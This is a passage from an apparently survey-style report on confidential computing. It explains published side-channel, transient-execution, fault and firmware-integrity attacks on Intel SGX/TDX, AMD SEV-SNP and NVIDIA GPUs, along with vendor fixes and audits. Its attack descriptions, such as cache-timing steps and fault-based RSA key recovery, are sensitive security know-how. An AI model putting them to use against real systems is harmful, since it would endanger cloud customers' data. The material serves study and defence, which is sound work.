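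They also found an attack, which they called StumbleStepping, that uses the countermeasure itself. The module runs those extra instructions one at a time, and each time it uses a data structure that describes the guest. The hypervisor can't read this structure, but it can watch the structure's cache lines from another core and count the accesses to learn the number of instructions.

The researchers used both methods on a small leak in ECDSA, the signature scheme from the TEE.fail attack. The secret number *k* in each signature must be below a fixed limit. Two popular libraries, wolfSSL and OpenSSL, generated a longer random number and used division to bring it into range. The division code guessed the result and then corrected it in a loop, and the number of corrections depended on the leading bits of *k*. On one elliptic curve, about 15 signatures in a million revealed 15 bits. An attacker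 can combine such partial knowledge of *k* from many signatures to calculate the private key. Earlier researchers had noticed the leak but considered it negligible.

Intel's *TDXDown* (2024) says the company fixed the single-stepping flaw in version 1.5.06 of the module and rates its severity as low, 2.5 out of 10, but it puts StumbleStepping outside the scope of the countermeasure. Researchers inside Intel had separately found another way around the original design, according to the summary of a Black Hat Europe talk, *Improving Side-Channel Protections for Intel TDX* (2024).

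The repaired version was broken in less than a year. In TDXploit, Rauscher and colleagues used their own confidential VM to work out the countermeasure's internal state, which let them predict and even control its next actions. They could then single-step a guest with more than 99.99 percent accuracy, higher than with no countermeasure. Each step took 3.7 milliseconds. A million instructions would therefore take about an hour, so an attacker has to know roughly where the secret is. But the researchers needed only one run to steal the secret behind a one-time-password generator, the kind that produces six-digit login codes.

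For SGX, Intel took a different approach with AEX-Notify, which it developed with academic researchers. Each time the host resumes an opted-in enclave after an interrupt, the processor starts a small handler inside the enclave. The handler looks at the next instruction and loads everything it needs into the caches. The instruction then finishes so quickly that the timer is very unlikely to interrupt it. The handler also adds a random delay. In tests on 106 software libraries that enclaves use, the handler could protect 98 percent of instructions.

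AEX-Notify stops exact stepping, but Dutly and colleagues showed that an attacker can attack an enclave without it. They used simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which lets one core run two threads at once. Their thread shared a core with the enclave, and the competition between the two threads showed them whether an interrupt had hit the handler or the enclave's real code. With caching off, interrupts landed within a few instructions of the target. For the fastest memory-dependent instructions, they hit exactly one instruction 45 percent of the time.

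That is good enough if the secret stays the same, because the attacker can run the enclave repeatedly and average the counts. For secrets that change every time, the team used a variant in which only the longer branch ever triggers a second interrupt. They extracted an ECDSA key from an enclave with AEX-Notify switched on. Intel's two countermeasures don't stop the page-fault attack, which they weren't meant to address.

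### Power readings and performance counters

Processors measure their own power consumption, and software can read the result. In 2020, the PLATYPUS attack showed that these readings vary with the data an instruction handles. The built-in meter updates too slowly to measure a single instruction, but zero-stepping repeats the instruction until the meter shows its average power consumption. This let the researchers recover keys from SGX enclaves without physical access to the machine. Intel responded with microcode that makes the readings less precise when SGX is on, and operating systems stopped ordinary programs from reading them.

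Performance counters, another built-in instrument, record events such as taken branches to help programmers find out why code is slow. In 2024 Stefan Gast and his colleagues combined them with single-stepping in CounterSEVeillance, an attack on SEV-SNP guests. AMD answered that SEV doesn't protect performance counters. Gast told SecurityWeek that attacks by an untrusted hypervisor "are exactly what technologies like AMD SEV or Intel TDX are trying to prevent". Both statements are true, but AMD and Gast disagree about what customers should expect from the word "confidential".

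### Transient execution

All the attacks described so far reveal how a program behaves, and the attacker has to deduce the secret from that behavior. A program that behaves identically for every secret is safe from these attacks. Transient execution attacks, however, can expose the data itself.

Modern processors don't wait for each instruction to finish before starting the next. They carry on with a predicted result, or before a permission check is complete, and discard the work if it turns out to be wrong. Discarding restores the registers and memory but not the caches. A simple attack works like this:

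1. The attacker's code tries to read a byte that it has no right to read.
2. Before the processor has finished checking, it passes the byte to the next instructions, which use its value to choose one of 256 places in the attacker's own memory.
3. The check fails and the processor discards everything, but the chosen place is now in the cache.
4. The attacker times a read of all 256 places. The fast one gives the value of the byte.

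Meltdown, made public in January 2018, works this way. Spectre, announced at the same time, instead makes the processor mispredict, so that the victim's own code runs transiently in a harmful order. New versions keep appearing. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, September 2026) reports on Branch Target Reuse, which attacks the parts of web browsers, language runtimes and operating system kernels that generate code while they run.

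SGX seemed safe from Meltdown, which exploits the brief delay before a forbidden read raises an error. When a program outside an enclave tries to read the enclave's memory, the processor returns a fixed value and raises no error.

**Foreshadow**, an attack published in August 2018, bypassed the SGX check on enclave memory. Researchers in Belgium and a second team in Israel, the United States and Australia discovered it independently. A malicious kernel marked the enclave's page as absent. On Intel processors of the time, reading an absent page stopped address translation before the SGX check, but the processor still looked up the physical address left in the page-table entry in its first-level cache. If the enclave's data was there, the processor used it transiently. An attacker could load the enclave's saved registers into that cache by repeatedly resuming the enclave without letting it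 advance.

The researchers read the keys that Intel's own enclave used to sign attestations, so they could sign reports for enclaves that did not exist. Intel replaced the attestation keys and issued microcode that clears the first-level cache whenever a core leaves an enclave. Its next server processors had a fix in hardware. Clearing the cache doesn't help if an attacker's thread is running on the same core at the same time as the enclave, so Intel's attestation service also began to report whether a machine had SMT enabled.

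In 2019, researchers found a group of related flaws that leak whatever data is moving through the processor's internal buffers, though the attacker can't choose which address to read. Kisand and Randmets cite one of them, ZombieLoad, as a case in which stolen internal keys could undo every SGX guarantee.

**Load value injection**, from March 2020, reverses these attacks by putting data into a buffer instead of reading it out. The kernel arranges for one of the enclave's reads to fault, and the processor briefly supplies the attacker's value from the buffer in place of the real one. If the enclave's next instructions use that value as an address, they fetch a secret and leave a trace of it in the cache. Clearing buffers after the enclave stops doesn't help, because the attack happens while the enclave is running.

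Intel published tools that insert a barrier after each vulnerable read, so the processor waits for the real value. Developers had to recompile every enclave. The researchers who discovered the attack measured slowdowns of 2 to 19 times with full protection, among the largest caused by any side-channel fix. The attack is hard to carry out in practice, and developers had good reason to protect only their most sensitive code.

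**ÆPIC Leak**, from August 2022, let an attacker read enclave data directly rather than infer it from timing, so it was neither a transient attack nor, strictly speaking, a side channel. Software can control a core's interrupts through a set of registers that appear in memory. On some Intel processors, reading the unused gaps between those registers returned old data from the cache system, and that data could belong to an enclave. The attack required administrator rights, which SGX assumes the attacker has. Intel fixed the flaw with microcode, and newer processors can use a different interrupt interface that doesn't appear in memory.

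**Downfall**, an attack disclosed in August 2023, exploited the "gather" instruction, which collects values from scattered places in memory. To do this quickly, the processor keeps data in a buffer that other instructions also use, including those that encrypt with AES. Gather could transiently return old data from the buffer, including data from another program, VM or enclave. The flaw affected processors that Intel had presented as resistant to the 2018 and 2019 attacks. The microcode fix stops gather from passing on data early. Intel warned that some programs could run up to 50 percent slower, mostly scientific and graphics software that uses the instruction heavily.

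### SKYFALL

AMD's processors were unaffected by Foreshadow and, for several years, by most attacks in this group. *SKYFALL*, which researchers from ETH Zurich and Google disclosed in November 2026, shows that these processors have a comparable weakness.

One side channel is in the first-level data cache. The cache is divided into many sets, each with several slots called ways. An address determines the set, but the data could be in any of that set's ways. Searching all of them takes power, so AMD's processors predict the right one from a micro-tag, a short hash of the address, and check the full address only afterwards. Because the hash is short, many addresses share the same one.

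AMD has known for some time that this predictor can leak. The Register's *AMD, boffins clash over chip data-leak claims* (2020) described two attacks on it that affected processors sold from 2011 to 2019, though AMD disputed the findings. In July 2025, AMD disclosed the Transient Scheduler Attacks, which leak data when two virtual addresses, the kind normal programs use, have the same micro-tag. AMD designed its fixes on the assumption that only virtual addresses were involved.

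SKYFALL showed that the processor also computes micro-tags for physical addresses and for its own internal memory. An attacker can therefore pick one of their own virtual addresses whose hash matches that of some protected data. When the attacker reads from that address, the processor selects the cache way that holds the protected data and transiently uses that data.

The attack also needs the protected data to be in the cache at the right time. AMD's processors normally clean up after a guest stops, but they skip the cleanup if the hypervisor deliberately makes a guest fail to start. By the time the start fails, the processor has already loaded part of the guest's saved state. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the researchers recovered a guest's register values and a disk encryption key this way.

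To get the key, the researchers changed the guest's kernel so that it paused while the key was in the registers. A real attacker couldn't do that without changing the guest's measurement, but the researchers say one could instead use SEV-Step to advance the guest one instruction at a time until the key appeared. They did not need physical access or a mistake in the guest's code. Constant-time programming is no defence, because the attack reads the registers directly.

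The same technique exposed AMD's decrypted microcode updates and the memory of System Management Mode, a highly privileged mode that firmware uses. AMD has issued microcode dated 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers the matching platform firmware in November. Cloud customers have to wait for their provider to install these updates, but they can check whether the microcode is current because SEV-SNP's signing key depends on the microcode version.

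### What the defences cost

Microcode updates are the easiest fix for customers, who usually only have to require a newer version in the attestation report. A slowdown as large as the 50 percent after Downfall is unusual. Some fixes also need changes inside the guest. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Google told customers with VMs on AMD's Turin processors to patch their operating systems and then stop and restart every VM, because three side-channel flaws could leak data between programs in the same VM.

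Turning off SMT stops an attacker from running a thread on the victim's core at the same time as the victim, which is the best position for spying on it. Kisand and Randmets recommend turning SMT off for SGX, and Dutly and colleagues' attack requires it. But turning it off halves the machine's threads, and cloud companies mostly sell their processors by the thread, so they have an obvious reason to leave it on.

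Constant-time code deals with the cause of most leaks, because neither the path through the program nor the addresses it uses depend on a secret. In the RSA example, the program would always multiply, then choose between the two results without a branch:

result = (mask AND product) OR (NOT mask AND square)

The mask is all ones if the key bit is 1 and all zeros if it is 0. The processor executes the same instructions on the same addresses either way, so the page faults, cache lines and instruction counts are the same. Wilke and colleagues say that code written like this defeats all known side-channel attacks, though the ciphertext attacks on SEV are an exception.

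Constant-time code is difficult to write, partly because a compiler may put back a branch that the programmer removed. Wilke and colleagues examined how six cryptographic libraries choose *k*. They found that wolfSSL had a constant-time version for only a few curves, turned off by default, and that OpenSSL had none. The other four avoided the problem by drawing a new random number whenever the last one was too large.

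A program can hide which entry of a small table it needs by reading the whole table. To look up one of the 256 AES table entries, it can read all 256 and keep the one it needs. This is impractical for every query to a database with a million records. Oblivious RAM reads far fewer records and moves them around after each access, so that an observer can't connect one access with another. A typical design keeps the records in a tree. With a million records, the tree has about 20 levels, and fetching one record means reading and rewriting perhaps 80 blocks, which is still far slower than a normal lookup. The enclave must also keep a list of where each record is and hide its accesses to that list.

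Kisand and Randmets suggest saving effort by writing two versions of a function, a slow one for private data and a fast one for public data. They warn that programmers can easily call the wrong one.

### Who has to fix what

Vendors usually fix leaks in which the processor exposes data it should have kept secret, but they mostly leave programmers to deal with leaks that come from a program's own pattern of behaviour. Single-stepping falls between the two, and Intel describes its countermeasure as an extra layer of defence, not a guarantee.

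| Leak | Vendor's response | Left to software |
|---|---|---|
| Page faults | TDX module controls the private page tables, but the hypervisor can still block pages | Making page accesses independent of secrets |
| Cache timing | Programming advice | Constant-time code, oblivious memory access |
| Single-stepping | Built-in countermeasure on TDX, optional one on SGX | Switching on AEX-Notify; constant-time code |
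| Instruction counting on TDX | Out of scope for Intel | Constant-time code |
| Power readings | Less precise readings | Constant-time code helps only partly |
| Foreshadow, ÆPIC Leak, Downfall, SKYFALL | Microcode, firmware or new hardware | Rejecting machines without the update |
| Load value injection | Compiler tools | Recompiling every enclave |

Intel defends this division by saying that the libraries in the TDXdown attacks had flaws of their own, which someone might exploit without TDX. That is true, but outside a TEE, almost anyone who can count a program's instructions controls the kernel and can read the key directly instead.

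The libraries' maintainers don't always accept responsibility for these leaks. wolfSSL fixed its leak in version 5.6.6 and gave it a CVE. OpenSSL acknowledged the problem and started work on a fix, but it has a policy of not issuing CVEs for side-channel attacks from the same physical machine, which is where a confidential VM's attacker is. Since the chip maker leaves these leaks to the libraries, customers may never hear about one that doesn't get a CVE.

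## Integrity failures in firmware, start-up and processor logic

A side channel reveals secrets but leaves a program's results correct. A host can do more damage if it can change those results, or turn off the checks that keep it out of a TEE. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published six such attacks on SEV-SNP, five of them from one group at ETH Zurich. None of the six requires a probe on the memory bus.

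### A table that has to protect itself

SEV-SNP's Reverse Map Table is too large to keep on the chip, so AMD stores it in ordinary DRAM. Some of the table's entries cover the pages that hold the table itself and block the hypervisor from writing to them.

Those entries don't exist when the machine starts. The hypervisor sets aside memory for the table and asks the secure processor to fill it in, but the table can't protect anything until it is complete. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) calls this a Catch-22. AMD uses two temporary barriers to protect the table during setup. One is meant to stop the main processor's cores from writing to the table. The other, at the memory controller, discards any write that still arrives from a core or a device. Once the table is complete, the secure processor lifts the barriers and the normal page checks begin.

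An attacker who can alter the Reverse Map Table entries that protect the table itself can rewrite all the others. The usual next target is the page where the secure processor keeps a guest's measurement and launch settings. The secure processor encrypts this page, but only the Reverse Map Table stops the hypervisor from overwriting it, as Schlüter, Wech and Shinde explain in *FABRICKED*. An attacker who can write to the page can forge attestation by replacing the guest's measurement, as DDRop did on TDX.

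The attacker can also switch on debugging, as in DDRop, by altering the encrypted setting until it decrypts to the right value. In 1,006 trials, Schlüter and colleagues needed an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.6 milliseconds. The guest can't detect the failed attempts, and earlier attestation doesn't protect it, because the attacker changes the setting after the customer has seen the report. Once debugging is on, the hypervisor can have the secure processor decrypt the guest's memory.

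### RMPocalypse: a write that waits in the cache

AMD's two barriers did not stop the cores from changing cached copies of the table's memory. In RMPocalypse, the hypervisor makes such a change during start-up and leaves it in the cache until the secure processor lifts the barrier at the memory controller. The change then reaches DRAM. The normal page checks don't catch it, because the processor applies them when a core writes to the cache, not when the cache later writes to memory.

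According to the attack's website, *RMPocalypse* (2025), the attack needs only one 8-byte write and always succeeds. Schlüter and Shinde confirmed it on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, the three generations of AMD processor that support SEV-SNP. They forged attestation, enabled debugging, injected code into guests and restored old register values.

The researchers reported the flaw to AMD in February 2025. According to The Hacker News (2025), AMD describes it as a race condition and rates its severity 5.9 out of 10. A vulnerability record, GCVE (2025), lists TurinPI 1.0.0.6 as the fixed firmware for Zen 5 servers. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* dates that release to 30 June 2025, over three months before the attack became public.

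### Writes sent to the wrong place

AMD builds its server processors from several small chips and connects them through a network called the Infinity Fabric. When a component reads or writes an address, the fabric sends the request either to DRAM or to a device such as a USB controller. The secure processor sets the routing rules for DRAM before the main cores start. The BIOS sets the rules for devices, because the motherboard's maker knows which devices the board has. SEV-SNP's threat model treats the BIOS as untrusted and includes attackers who replace it.

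Fabricked exploits two mistakes in this arrangement. The BIOS should send the secure processor a request to lock the routing rules before the operating system starts. Schlüter and colleagues modified a BIOS so that it never sent the request, and the secure processor didn't check. They also found that the fabric applies the device rules first to requests from the secure processor, though not to those from the main cores, even when the address belongs to DRAM. The hypervisor can therefore add a rule that assigns the table's addresses to a device that doesn't exist. The fabric then discards the secure processor's writes to the table, start-up finishes without an error, and the table still holds whatever the hypervisor put there beforehand.

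Some motherboards accept only a BIOS that their maker has signed, but this offers little protection here because cloud companies often have their own boards. The researchers tested one Zen 5 processor, but AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) also lists fixes for Zen 3 and Zen 4 servers, along with the firmware versions that customers should require in an attestation report.

BreakFAST doesn't depend on start-up. The hypervisor can't change the chip's most sensitive settings, but it can choose the addresses at which some on-chip components appear. It makes one of these components overlap with the memory of a guest that the attacker owns, then has the secure processor perform a routine operation on that memory. The write goes to the component instead, with the highest privileges on the chip. Security researchers call a trusted program misused in this way a confused deputy. Giersfeld,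 Schlüter and Shinde used this method in *BREAKFAST* to disable the check that keeps devices out of guests' memory. The attack worked every time on Zen 4 and Zen 5, and took 1 to 25 milliseconds.

In its bulletin on BreakFAST, AMD (2026) gives the more serious of the two underlying flaws a severity score of 8.5. AMD removed the attestation values from the bulletin in September 2026, so customers can no longer use it to recognise a patched machine.

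The ETH researchers call this family interconnect corruption attacks, or XCA. *Staleus* (2026), on their XCA website, describes another member, in which the hypervisor changes a setting so that the secure processor ignores the caches and works with outdated data from DRAM. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* rates this flaw 4.0.

Mior, the latest of these attacks, again leaves part of the Reverse Map Table unfinished. This time the attacker diverts the secure processor's reads and writes to a graphics card, and XCA's *Mior* (2026) reports that the start-up checks still pass. The researchers believe the secure processor checks the values by reading them back, which the card's memory makes possible. According to The Hacker News, Mior also works with ciphertext hiding turned on, and the researchers consider it unrelated to the flaw AMD fixed after Fabricked. They suspect Zen 3 and Zen 4 are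 vulnerable too, but had no machine of either generation with a BIOS they could change.

| Attack | Made public | Confirmed on | Success rate | AMD's fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | October 2025 | Zen 3, Zen 4, Zen 5 | 100% | June 2025 for Zen 5 |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Zen 5 | 100% for forged attestation | November–December 2025 |
| BreakFAST | May 2026 | Zen 4, Zen 5 | 100% | November–December 2025 |
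| Staleus | 2026 | Zen 4, Zen 5 | 100% | November–December 2025 |
| Mior | November 2026 | Zen 5 | 1,000 of 1,000 attempts | SEV firmware dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |

RMPocalypse exploited a gap between two barriers, while the other four attacks exploited the fabric's settings. AMD designed the fabric for computers with a trustworthy BIOS and hypervisor, and both can still configure it. SEV-SNP no longer treats them as trusted, but the secure processor still relied on the fabric to send its reads and writes to the right place, as XCA explains. AMD has so far fixed one weakness at a time. Dozens of components have settings that affect one another, so other weaknesses may well remain.

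AMD's severity scores understate how complete these attacks are. AMD scored Fabricked as a loss of integrity but not of confidentiality, even though an attacker who switches on debugging can read the whole guest.

### Making the processor compute wrongly

A host can also cause errors in the guest's own calculations without attacking the access checks. Plundervolt, announced in December 2019, did this to SGX. Many Intel processors let privileged software lower a core's voltage, usually to save power. If the host lowered it slightly too far while an enclave was running, some multiplications gave wrong results. Memory encryption did not prevent this, because the error happened inside the processor. Intel released updates that disable the voltage control, and its attestation service began to report whether the control was disabled on a machine.

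One wrong multiplication can expose an RSA key. To save time, RSA software often computes a signature in two halves, one for each of the secret primes *p* and *q*, and then combines them. If only the half for *q* contains an error, the faulty signature s′ is still correct with respect to *p*. Anyone who knows the message *m* and the public values *e* and *n* (which is *p* times *q*) can then calculate:

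p = gcd(s′ᵉ − m, n)

Here gcd means the greatest common divisor. For a toy key with n = 55 and e = 3, the correct signature for m = 2 is 18, but an error in one half might give 8 instead. Then 8³ − 2 = 510, and gcd(510, 55) = 5, which is one of the secret primes.

CacheWarp, disclosed in November 2023, undoes a guest's writes. A processor normally keeps new data in its cache before copying it to DRAM. *CacheWarp* (2024) showed that a hypervisor can interrupt a guest and discard changed cache lines before the processor copies them, so the guest continues with old data. The effect resembles DDRop's dropped writes, but the attacker needs no interposer. Suppose a login program stores 0 in a variable and changes it to 1 if the password is wrong. If the hypervisor discards the change, the program reads 0 and lets the user in. The researchers logged in to an OpenSSH server without a password, gained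 root access through sudo and recovered an RSA key. AMD issued microcode for Zen 3 and fixed the flaw in Zen 4.

StackWarp, made public in January 2026, moves a guest's stack pointer, the register that holds a program's current position in its stack. AMD's processors have a circuit called the stack engine that tracks changes to the stack pointer to save work elsewhere. An undocumented setting turns the stack engine on or off, and the two threads on a core share this setting when SMT is on. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) found in *StackWarp* that the processor doesn't synchronise the two threads properly when one of them changes the setting. A hypervisor on one thread can therefore shift the stack pointer of a guest on the other by a chosen amount, up to 640 bytes at a time.

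The guest then reads the wrong variable or returns to the wrong address. Zhang and colleagues recovered a 2,048-bit RSA key from a single faulty signature, bypassed the password checks in OpenSSH and sudo, and ran their own code in the guest's kernel. They found the flaw by flipping bits in the processor's configuration registers while test programs in a guest on the other thread checked for wrong results. The synchronisation error appeared on all eight processors they tested, from the first Zen generation to Zen 5.

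StackWarp can't work if SMT is off. Giersfeld and colleagues note that a guest's launch settings specify whether it may run with SMT, and that attestation covers these settings. A customer can insist on a machine without SMT, though the provider may charge more for it. AMD released microcode in July 2025, less than four months after the researchers reported the flaw, and it publishes the versions customers should require. AMD rates the severity at 3.2 or 4.6, depending on the version of the scoring system. That seems low for a flaw that lets the host run code in a guest's kernel.

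Microcode fixes are only useful if the processor rejects microcode from anyone but AMD. Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4* (2025) reports that Google notified AMD in September 2024 of a flaw in how its processors verified microcode signatures. AMD fixed the flaw in December 2024, and the companies disclosed it in February 2025.

### An audit of TDX

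TDX depends less on a separate security processor and more on the TDX module. Google engineers examined version 1.5 of the module in the second and third quarters of 2025, using documentation and source code from Intel. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*.

Live migration moves a running confidential VM to another machine, for example so that a provider can replace faulty hardware. The hypervisors on both machines carry the guest's data but must not be able to read or change it. A small helper VM on each side checks the other machine's attestation evidence and exchanges encryption keys, and the TDX modules encrypt the guest's memory and registers for transfer. The guest can keep running during much of the copying, so the source machine must resend any pages that change. The modules must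 also ensure that only one copy of the guest ever runs.

Migration also gives the module a second way to build a guest, from imported data. The host can interrupt an import and resume it later, and the module must check that no other import interfered in between. Migration and support for running VMs inside a confidential VM together added 34,862 lines of code to the module.

The team focused on the functions a hypervisor can call. Unlike the reviewers in Google's earlier review, they had a machine that could run TDX, and they wrote a Python toolkit to try unusual sequences of calls and build working exploits. They found one vulnerability that lets the hypervisor fully compromise a guest, and four that let a malicious hypervisor or guest read the module's confidential memory. Intel fixed all five in versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14, depending on the processor. Google found no evidence that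 anyone had used them against its customers.

The audit also tested how well language models could find vulnerabilities and variants of known ones. Swidowski and colleagues say the models had improved significantly since the earlier review. Frama-C and CodeQL, two conventional tools for analysing source code, had found little. The team used Google's Gemini to help analyse the code and NotebookLM to navigate Intel's long specifications. In their summary, the team attributes the five vulnerabilities to the whole assessment, which also included manual review and live testing, so that total doesn't measure what Gemini can find by itself.

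MCHECK is the part of TDX that checks whether the BIOS has configured the machine safely. The engineers could not review its source code because it wasn't available, and Swidowski and colleagues describe MCHECK as undocumented, closed source and complex. The Fabricked attack succeeded against the equivalent checks on AMD's processors.

### Maturing technology or too much hidden code

Swidowski and colleagues see their findings as a normal part of developing a security technology, which needs repeated refinement and other defences around it. AMD's response times give this view some support. AMD released fixes for Fabricked within about four and a half months of the report and for BreakFAST within three, in both cases long before the attacks became public. In February, AMD (2026) listed further flaws found by its own staff and outside auditors, including one in a debug interface that it rated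 8.7. For many of these flaws, customers can also use attestation to reject machines that lack the fix.

But the attacks on SEV-SNP's start-up and interconnect each gave the host control over a guest, almost without fail, and RMPocalypse worked on every generation AMD had sold with SEV-SNP. Early patching is also less reassuring than for ordinary software. Schlüter and colleagues point out that cloud companies, who may be the attackers, have to hear of a flaw before their customers do, so that they can install the fix. In the months between AMD's release of the Fabricked fix and its public notice, a dishonest provider could have studied the update while its customers knew nothing about the flaw.

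The critics' case therefore seems stronger for SEV-SNP's start-up and interconnect, where untrusted software still controls settings that the security depends on, than for CacheWarp and StackWarp, which were faults that AMD could fix individually.

Intel may have a better record on this kind of attack partly because outsiders can examine so little. Schlüter and colleagues tried to study how Intel checks its interconnect, but gave up because the mechanism is proprietary and undocumented, and turned to AMD, which publishes source code for some of its firmware. Google reviewers had earlier considered a malicious BIOS on TDX and found no weakness, but they complained about missing specifications and source code. If openness mainly brings a company bad publicity, its competitors have little reason to be as open.

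The ETH researchers want AMD to keep opening its firmware to inspection. A stronger remedy would be formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification in every case. The researchers doubt that anyone can verify the Infinity Fabric at its present scale, and argue for redesigning such interconnects from scratch. Verifying only the firmware would be easier but could miss the problem. A proof that the secure processor fills in the Reverse Map Table correctly would probably assume that its writes reach memory, and Fabricked violates that assumption without changing the firmware.

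## Confidential computing on GPUs

A confidential VM protects data only inside the CPU and in the VM's own memory, but large AI models do most of their computing on graphics processors (GPUs). A company that runs a model on a rented server has to send the model's weights and each user's prompt to the GPU and collect the results. All of this data crosses the PCIe bus, which the host can monitor, and sits in the GPU's memory, which an administrator of an ordinary server can read.

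Disks and network cards are exposed in the same way, but a VM can encrypt data before giving it to them, because they only store it or pass it on. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), an IBM Research and Ohio State University study of NVIDIA's design, points out that a GPU has to compute on readable data. The GPU therefore needs its own protection. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and extended it with its Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200 and B300. The mode works only alongside a confidential VM on Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP.

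### Starting the GPU in confidential mode

The host turns on confidential computing mode through a setting stored in a small chip attached to the GPU, and the change takes effect at the next reset. A malicious host could leave the mode off, so the customer has to verify through attestation that it is on.

A security processor inside the GPU starts first and checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware for the control processor, which manages the rest of the chip. The driver in the VM supplies this firmware through memory that the host can alter, but the signature check stops the host from substituting its own version.

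The GPU also sets up a firewall that blocks the host from a protected region of GPU memory and from most of the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall on an H100 by reading its whole 16-megabyte register space, four bytes at a time. In confidential mode, 99.78 percent of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned other values. NVIDIA doesn't publish what most of its registers do, and the researchers want it to explain why those 1,042 locations need to stay visible.

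Next, the driver and the control processor agree on a shared secret over the bus without revealing it to anyone listening. On the H100, they derive 44 keys from it, with separate keys for different engines and transfer directions.

GPU attestation resembles the CPU version. NVIDIA builds a unique identity key into each GPU. To sign its reports, the GPU derives a second key from its built-in secret and measurements of its firmware. Software in the VM follows the certificates up to NVIDIA's root key, uses an NVIDIA service to check whether any have been revoked, and compares the report's measurements with the values NVIDIA publishes for each firmware and driver version. According to release notes from NVIDIA (2025), the driver accepts no work until the attestation software marks the GPU as ready. Users can also mark it as ready by hand, so a careless user could skip attestation.

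### One batch of prompts, there and back

Suppose the weights are already on the GPU, having arrived by the route described below, and the VM receives a batch of 32 prompts.

1. The VM converts the prompts into tokens, the numbered pieces of text that a language model works with, in its private memory.
2. The driver encrypts the tokens and puts them in a staging buffer, also called a bounce buffer. This is ordinary shared memory, so the host can read it but sees only ciphertext.
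3. One of the GPU's copy engines, the units that move data, fetches the ciphertext over PCIe. It checks that nobody has changed the data and decrypts it into the protected region.
4. The VM sends the GPU its commands, which it also encrypts or signs.
5. The GPU runs the model on readable data. Once a compute unit has used the protected region, the hardware stops it from accessing any memory outside.
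6. If the model is spread over several GPUs, they exchange intermediate results, called activations, over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs.
7. A copy engine encrypts the new tokens with a different key and places them in a staging buffer. The VM copies them into private memory and decrypts them.

The staging buffers have the freshness protection that TDX and SEV-SNP lack for main memory. The VM and the GPU each count the messages on a channel and use the count in the encryption, so an old message fails its check (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*).

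Gu and colleagues found that the VM and the GPU's control processor leave most of the bookkeeping for their command queue unencrypted. A host can read this bookkeeping to follow the progress of commands, and may be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them by changing the queue's pointers. The time one type of transfer takes also gives some indication of its size. The researchers reported these problems to NVIDIA but did not recover any user's data through them. They couldn't fully assess the path that ordinary GPU programs use, because NVIDIA keeps much of the software for it closed-source.

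### Links between GPUs

The largest models don't fit on one GPU, so the protection has to cover several. On Hopper, NVIDIA offers a mode called Protected PCIe, which gives a single VM all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. Attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches, but data crosses NVLink unencrypted because NVIDIA removed NVLink encryption from this mode to improve performance. No other customer's VM shares the GPUs, so the remaining danger is that someone with a probe inside the server could read this traffic.

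Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic in hardware. Software support took longer. In August 2025, NVIDIA's release notes still limited a confidential VM to one B200. By mid-2026, a confidential VM could use eight. For the next generation, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single protected domain that covers a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 CPUs.

These links stop at the edge of the server or rack. Large AI systems usually use GPUDirect RDMA to move data straight between a GPU and a network card, but confidential mode blocks it, so data for another server has to go through the CPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier measurements in which this route limited throughput to 3 gigabytes per second, compared with 40 normally.

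### Is GPU memory encrypted?

Data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips inside the same package as the processor. Chrapek and colleagues write that the H100 leaves HBM unencrypted and that the B100, a Blackwell chip, encrypts it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) also describes data as encrypted in the B200's memory, but Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed the security.

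NVIDIA leaves the H100's HBM unencrypted because it considers memory inside the package safe from common attack tools such as interposers. Its documents do not establish whether Blackwell encrypts HBM. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper added encrypted NVLink when it was updated for Blackwell, but it never states that Blackwell encrypts HBM. One sentence mentions keys for "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which is too vague to settle the question.

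According to the release notes, the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU, encrypts traffic to its memory. The notes contain no such statement about the B200. NVIDIA had a reason to treat the two differently, because the RTX PRO 6000's memory chips are outside the GPU package, where an attacker could reach the wires.

| GPU | Location of memory | Encryption of memory, according to NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and other Hopper data-centre GPUs | Inside the package | None |
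| B200, B300 | Inside the package | Not claimed |
| RTX PRO 6000 | Outside the package | Yes |
| Rubin | Inside the package | "Protects" memory; encryption not specified |

On Hopper, and probably on the B200 and B300, the weights sit unencrypted in HBM. The firewall blocks the host's software from reading them, but only the package protects them from a physical probe. Gu and colleagues describe the package as layers of dense wiring that an attacker would probably destroy while trying to reach the memory.

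Chrapek and colleagues consider CPU TEEs more secure partly because the GPU's HBM is not encrypted. That argument looks weaker now that researchers have attacked encrypted server memory with equipment costing less than $1,000, and nobody can insert a cheap interposer between a GPU and its HBM. However, the confidential VM's memory is still on ordinary modules, and the weights and prompts normally pass through it before reaching the GPU.

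### Connecting the GPU directly

Staging buffers exist because TDX and SEV-SNP keep all devices out of a guest's private memory. Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV-TIO let a guest give a device access to that memory after checking it. Both use TDISP, an industry standard for establishing trust between a VM and a device. A companion standard, IDE, encrypts the PCIe link and detects tampering.

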